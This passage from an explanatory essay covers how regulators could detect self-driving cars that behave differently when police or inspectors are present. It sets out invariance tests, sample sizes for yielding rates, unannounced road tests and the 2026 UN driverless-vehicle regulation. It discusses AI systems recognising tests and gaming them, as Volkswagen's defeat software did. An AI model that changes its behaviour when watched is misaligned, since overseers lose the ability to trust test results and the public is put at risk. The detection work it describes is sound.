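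For each feature of a test scene, the tester should ask whether it changes what could happen on the road or only who would find out. The car has to respond to a police officer holding up a hand in the road, or to a police car with its lights flashing. A bystander filming from the kerb may be about to cross, so the tester should put him behind a railing or at an upstairs window, where he can record the car but not walk in front of it.

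The car's behaviour should not vary with a pedestrian's religion, which has no bearing on crossing the road. But a blind man may not know that the car has stopped, and a woman with a walking frame needs longer to cross. The test should allow the car to slow earlier and wait longer for them, while still requiring it to yield at least as often as it does to anybody else and to set off no sooner.

Testers should count it as a failure if a car becomes either more or less cautious because an observer is present. A car that leaves pedestrians more room whenever a police car is parked nearby could have left them that room on every other street too.

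### How many crossings a test needs

Suppose a self-driving car yields 98% of the time when a marked police car is parked by the crossing, and a regulator wants to know whether that rate falls to 95% when the parked car is unmarked. That drop would more than double the share of people left waiting, from 2 in 100 to 5 in 100.

The regulator has to choose how often the test may be wrong. The usual choices are a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, known as the significance level, and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, known as the power. If p and q are the two yielding rates, the standard formula is:

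crossings per condition = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With p = 0.98 and q = 0.95, the test needs about 585 crossings per condition, or 1,170 in all. If each staged crossing took three minutes, the test would take about 58 hours, which a regulator could manage.

A test needs more crossings to detect a smaller difference. About 135 per condition would be enough to detect a fall from 98% to 90%, but detecting a fall from 98% to 97% would take about 3,800. That many would be impractical on a street but easy in a simulator.

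Simulation also lets the tester run exactly the same scene with and without the police car and count the scenes in which the self-driving car's decision changes. If the police car made no difference, changes in each direction would be about equally likely, and the chance of six changes all going the same way would be about 1 in 32. If removing the police car makes the self-driving car stop yielding in 3% of scenes and never has the opposite effect, about 260 scenes, each run twice, would give the test the same 80% power.

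Testers can also measure the distance at which the car starts braking, which would reveal late braking that a yielding rate would miss. If that distance typically varies by 5 metres from one crossing to the next, about 100 crossings per condition would be enough to detect that the car brakes 2 metres later when the police car is unmarked.

A test that finds no difference does not prove there is none. If a car yielded 98% of the time in both sets of 585 crossings, the true rates could still plausibly differ by 1.6 percentage points. In a fleet that meets 200,000 pedestrians a day, a gap that size could affect 3,200 of them.

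On a real street, the regulator should choose at random which parked car to use for each block of crossings, so that the weather and traffic don't favour one of them. A test of bias needs several pedestrians from each group, trained to follow the same script as in other staged crossings. If only one Black man and one white man each crossed 585 times, a difference in yielding might be due to their height or the way they walk.

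### Certification by several means

A regulator who suspects that a car behaves differently under test can run unannounced tests on public roads, using cars taken from ordinary service and pedestrians the company doesn't know about. The car then has no obvious way to recognise the test. More track tests wouldn't settle the matter, because they are the easiest for software to recognise. But track tests are still necessary for situations that would be unsafe to stage with real pedestrians, such as a child running out from behind a van.

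Varying the scenarios makes it harder for a company to prepare for the test. If assessors choose the crossing, the weather and the pedestrian's clothes after the developers have finished the software, it cannot pass just by memorising the conditions. A software audit can find a function written deliberately, such as Volkswagen's, and confirm that the cars on the street run the version that passed. It is less useful for a neural network, where unwanted behaviour may be spread across millions of parameters. An invariance test works in both cases because testers only need to observe how the car behaves.

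The United Nations has chosen a similar mixture. On 24 June 2026, its forum on vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists the main requirements. Manufacturers must run a safety management system that auditors check, and show through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads that the car poses no unreasonable risk. They must also monitor how the cars perform in service and fit them with equipment that records safety data.

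The vote did not bring the rules into force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, calls the text draft Regulation No. 185. Unless more than one-fifth of the countries in a 1958 agreement object within six months, it will count as adopted and take effect. The earliest possible date is late January 2027, although UN News reported in June that it would take about a month.

Countries in the 1958 agreement generally accept one another's approvals, so a car that one of them approves can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada do not belong to it. They voted to add the same rules to a separate 1998 agreement, under which countries do not recognize one another's approvals, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says each country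 in the 1998 agreement is expected to start incorporating some or all of the rules into its own law. The vote alone therefore creates no new duty for Waymo in San Francisco.

The regulation depends heavily on the manufacturer's own evidence. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced*, a record kept by a website that follows vehicle regulation, quotes a co-chair of the working group as saying that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with a pass mark. That is reasonable for software that changes every few weeks and can meet a vast range of situations, and it avoids a fixed test of the kind that Volkswagen exploited. But a company that chooses most of the scenarios itself may never test the ones its cars would handle badly.

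In April 2026, the engineering body SAE proposed letting assessors request tests of situations they found missing from the manufacturer's evidence and vary the scenarios the manufacturer had already used, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). An assessor could then ask to repeat a crossing test with a parked police car or with a pedestrian in a wheelchair. GlobalAutoRegs lists this as a proposal and does not record whether the working group accepted it.

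Governments are already discussing changes. In papers for a meeting in October 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, Britain pointed out that the regulation has no provisions for assessing some of its requirements. Japan raised the problem of end-to-end systems, which rely on a single AI model. It is hard to find out why such a system made a decision, or to get it to make the same decision again. In an invariance test, assessors should therefore run each scene many times, so that they don't mistake random variation for a response to the police car.

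The European Commission's paper for the same meeting concerned safety indicators, including near misses as well as crashes. It tested some of them on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The best, based on the distance to the vehicle ahead, ranked a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88.3% of the time. Such indicators could help regulators find dangerous driving before anyone is hurt, but a car that stays well clear of people and never lets them cross would also score well.

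Manufacturers have to report "critical and significant occurrences" in service, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. A single failure to yield that hurts nobody may not qualify. Regulators could instead ask for yielding rates, calculated the same way from logs of announced tests, unannounced tests and everyday driving at similar crossings. If a car yielded 98% of the time with inspectors present and 95% without them, regulators would see the difference even if nobody could find its cause in the software.

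The company would still be evaluating its own cars, so somebody has to check the logs against independent recordings, such as those from Austin's school-bus cameras. The checks also have to continue after certification, because a result from May is poor evidence about software the company released in September.
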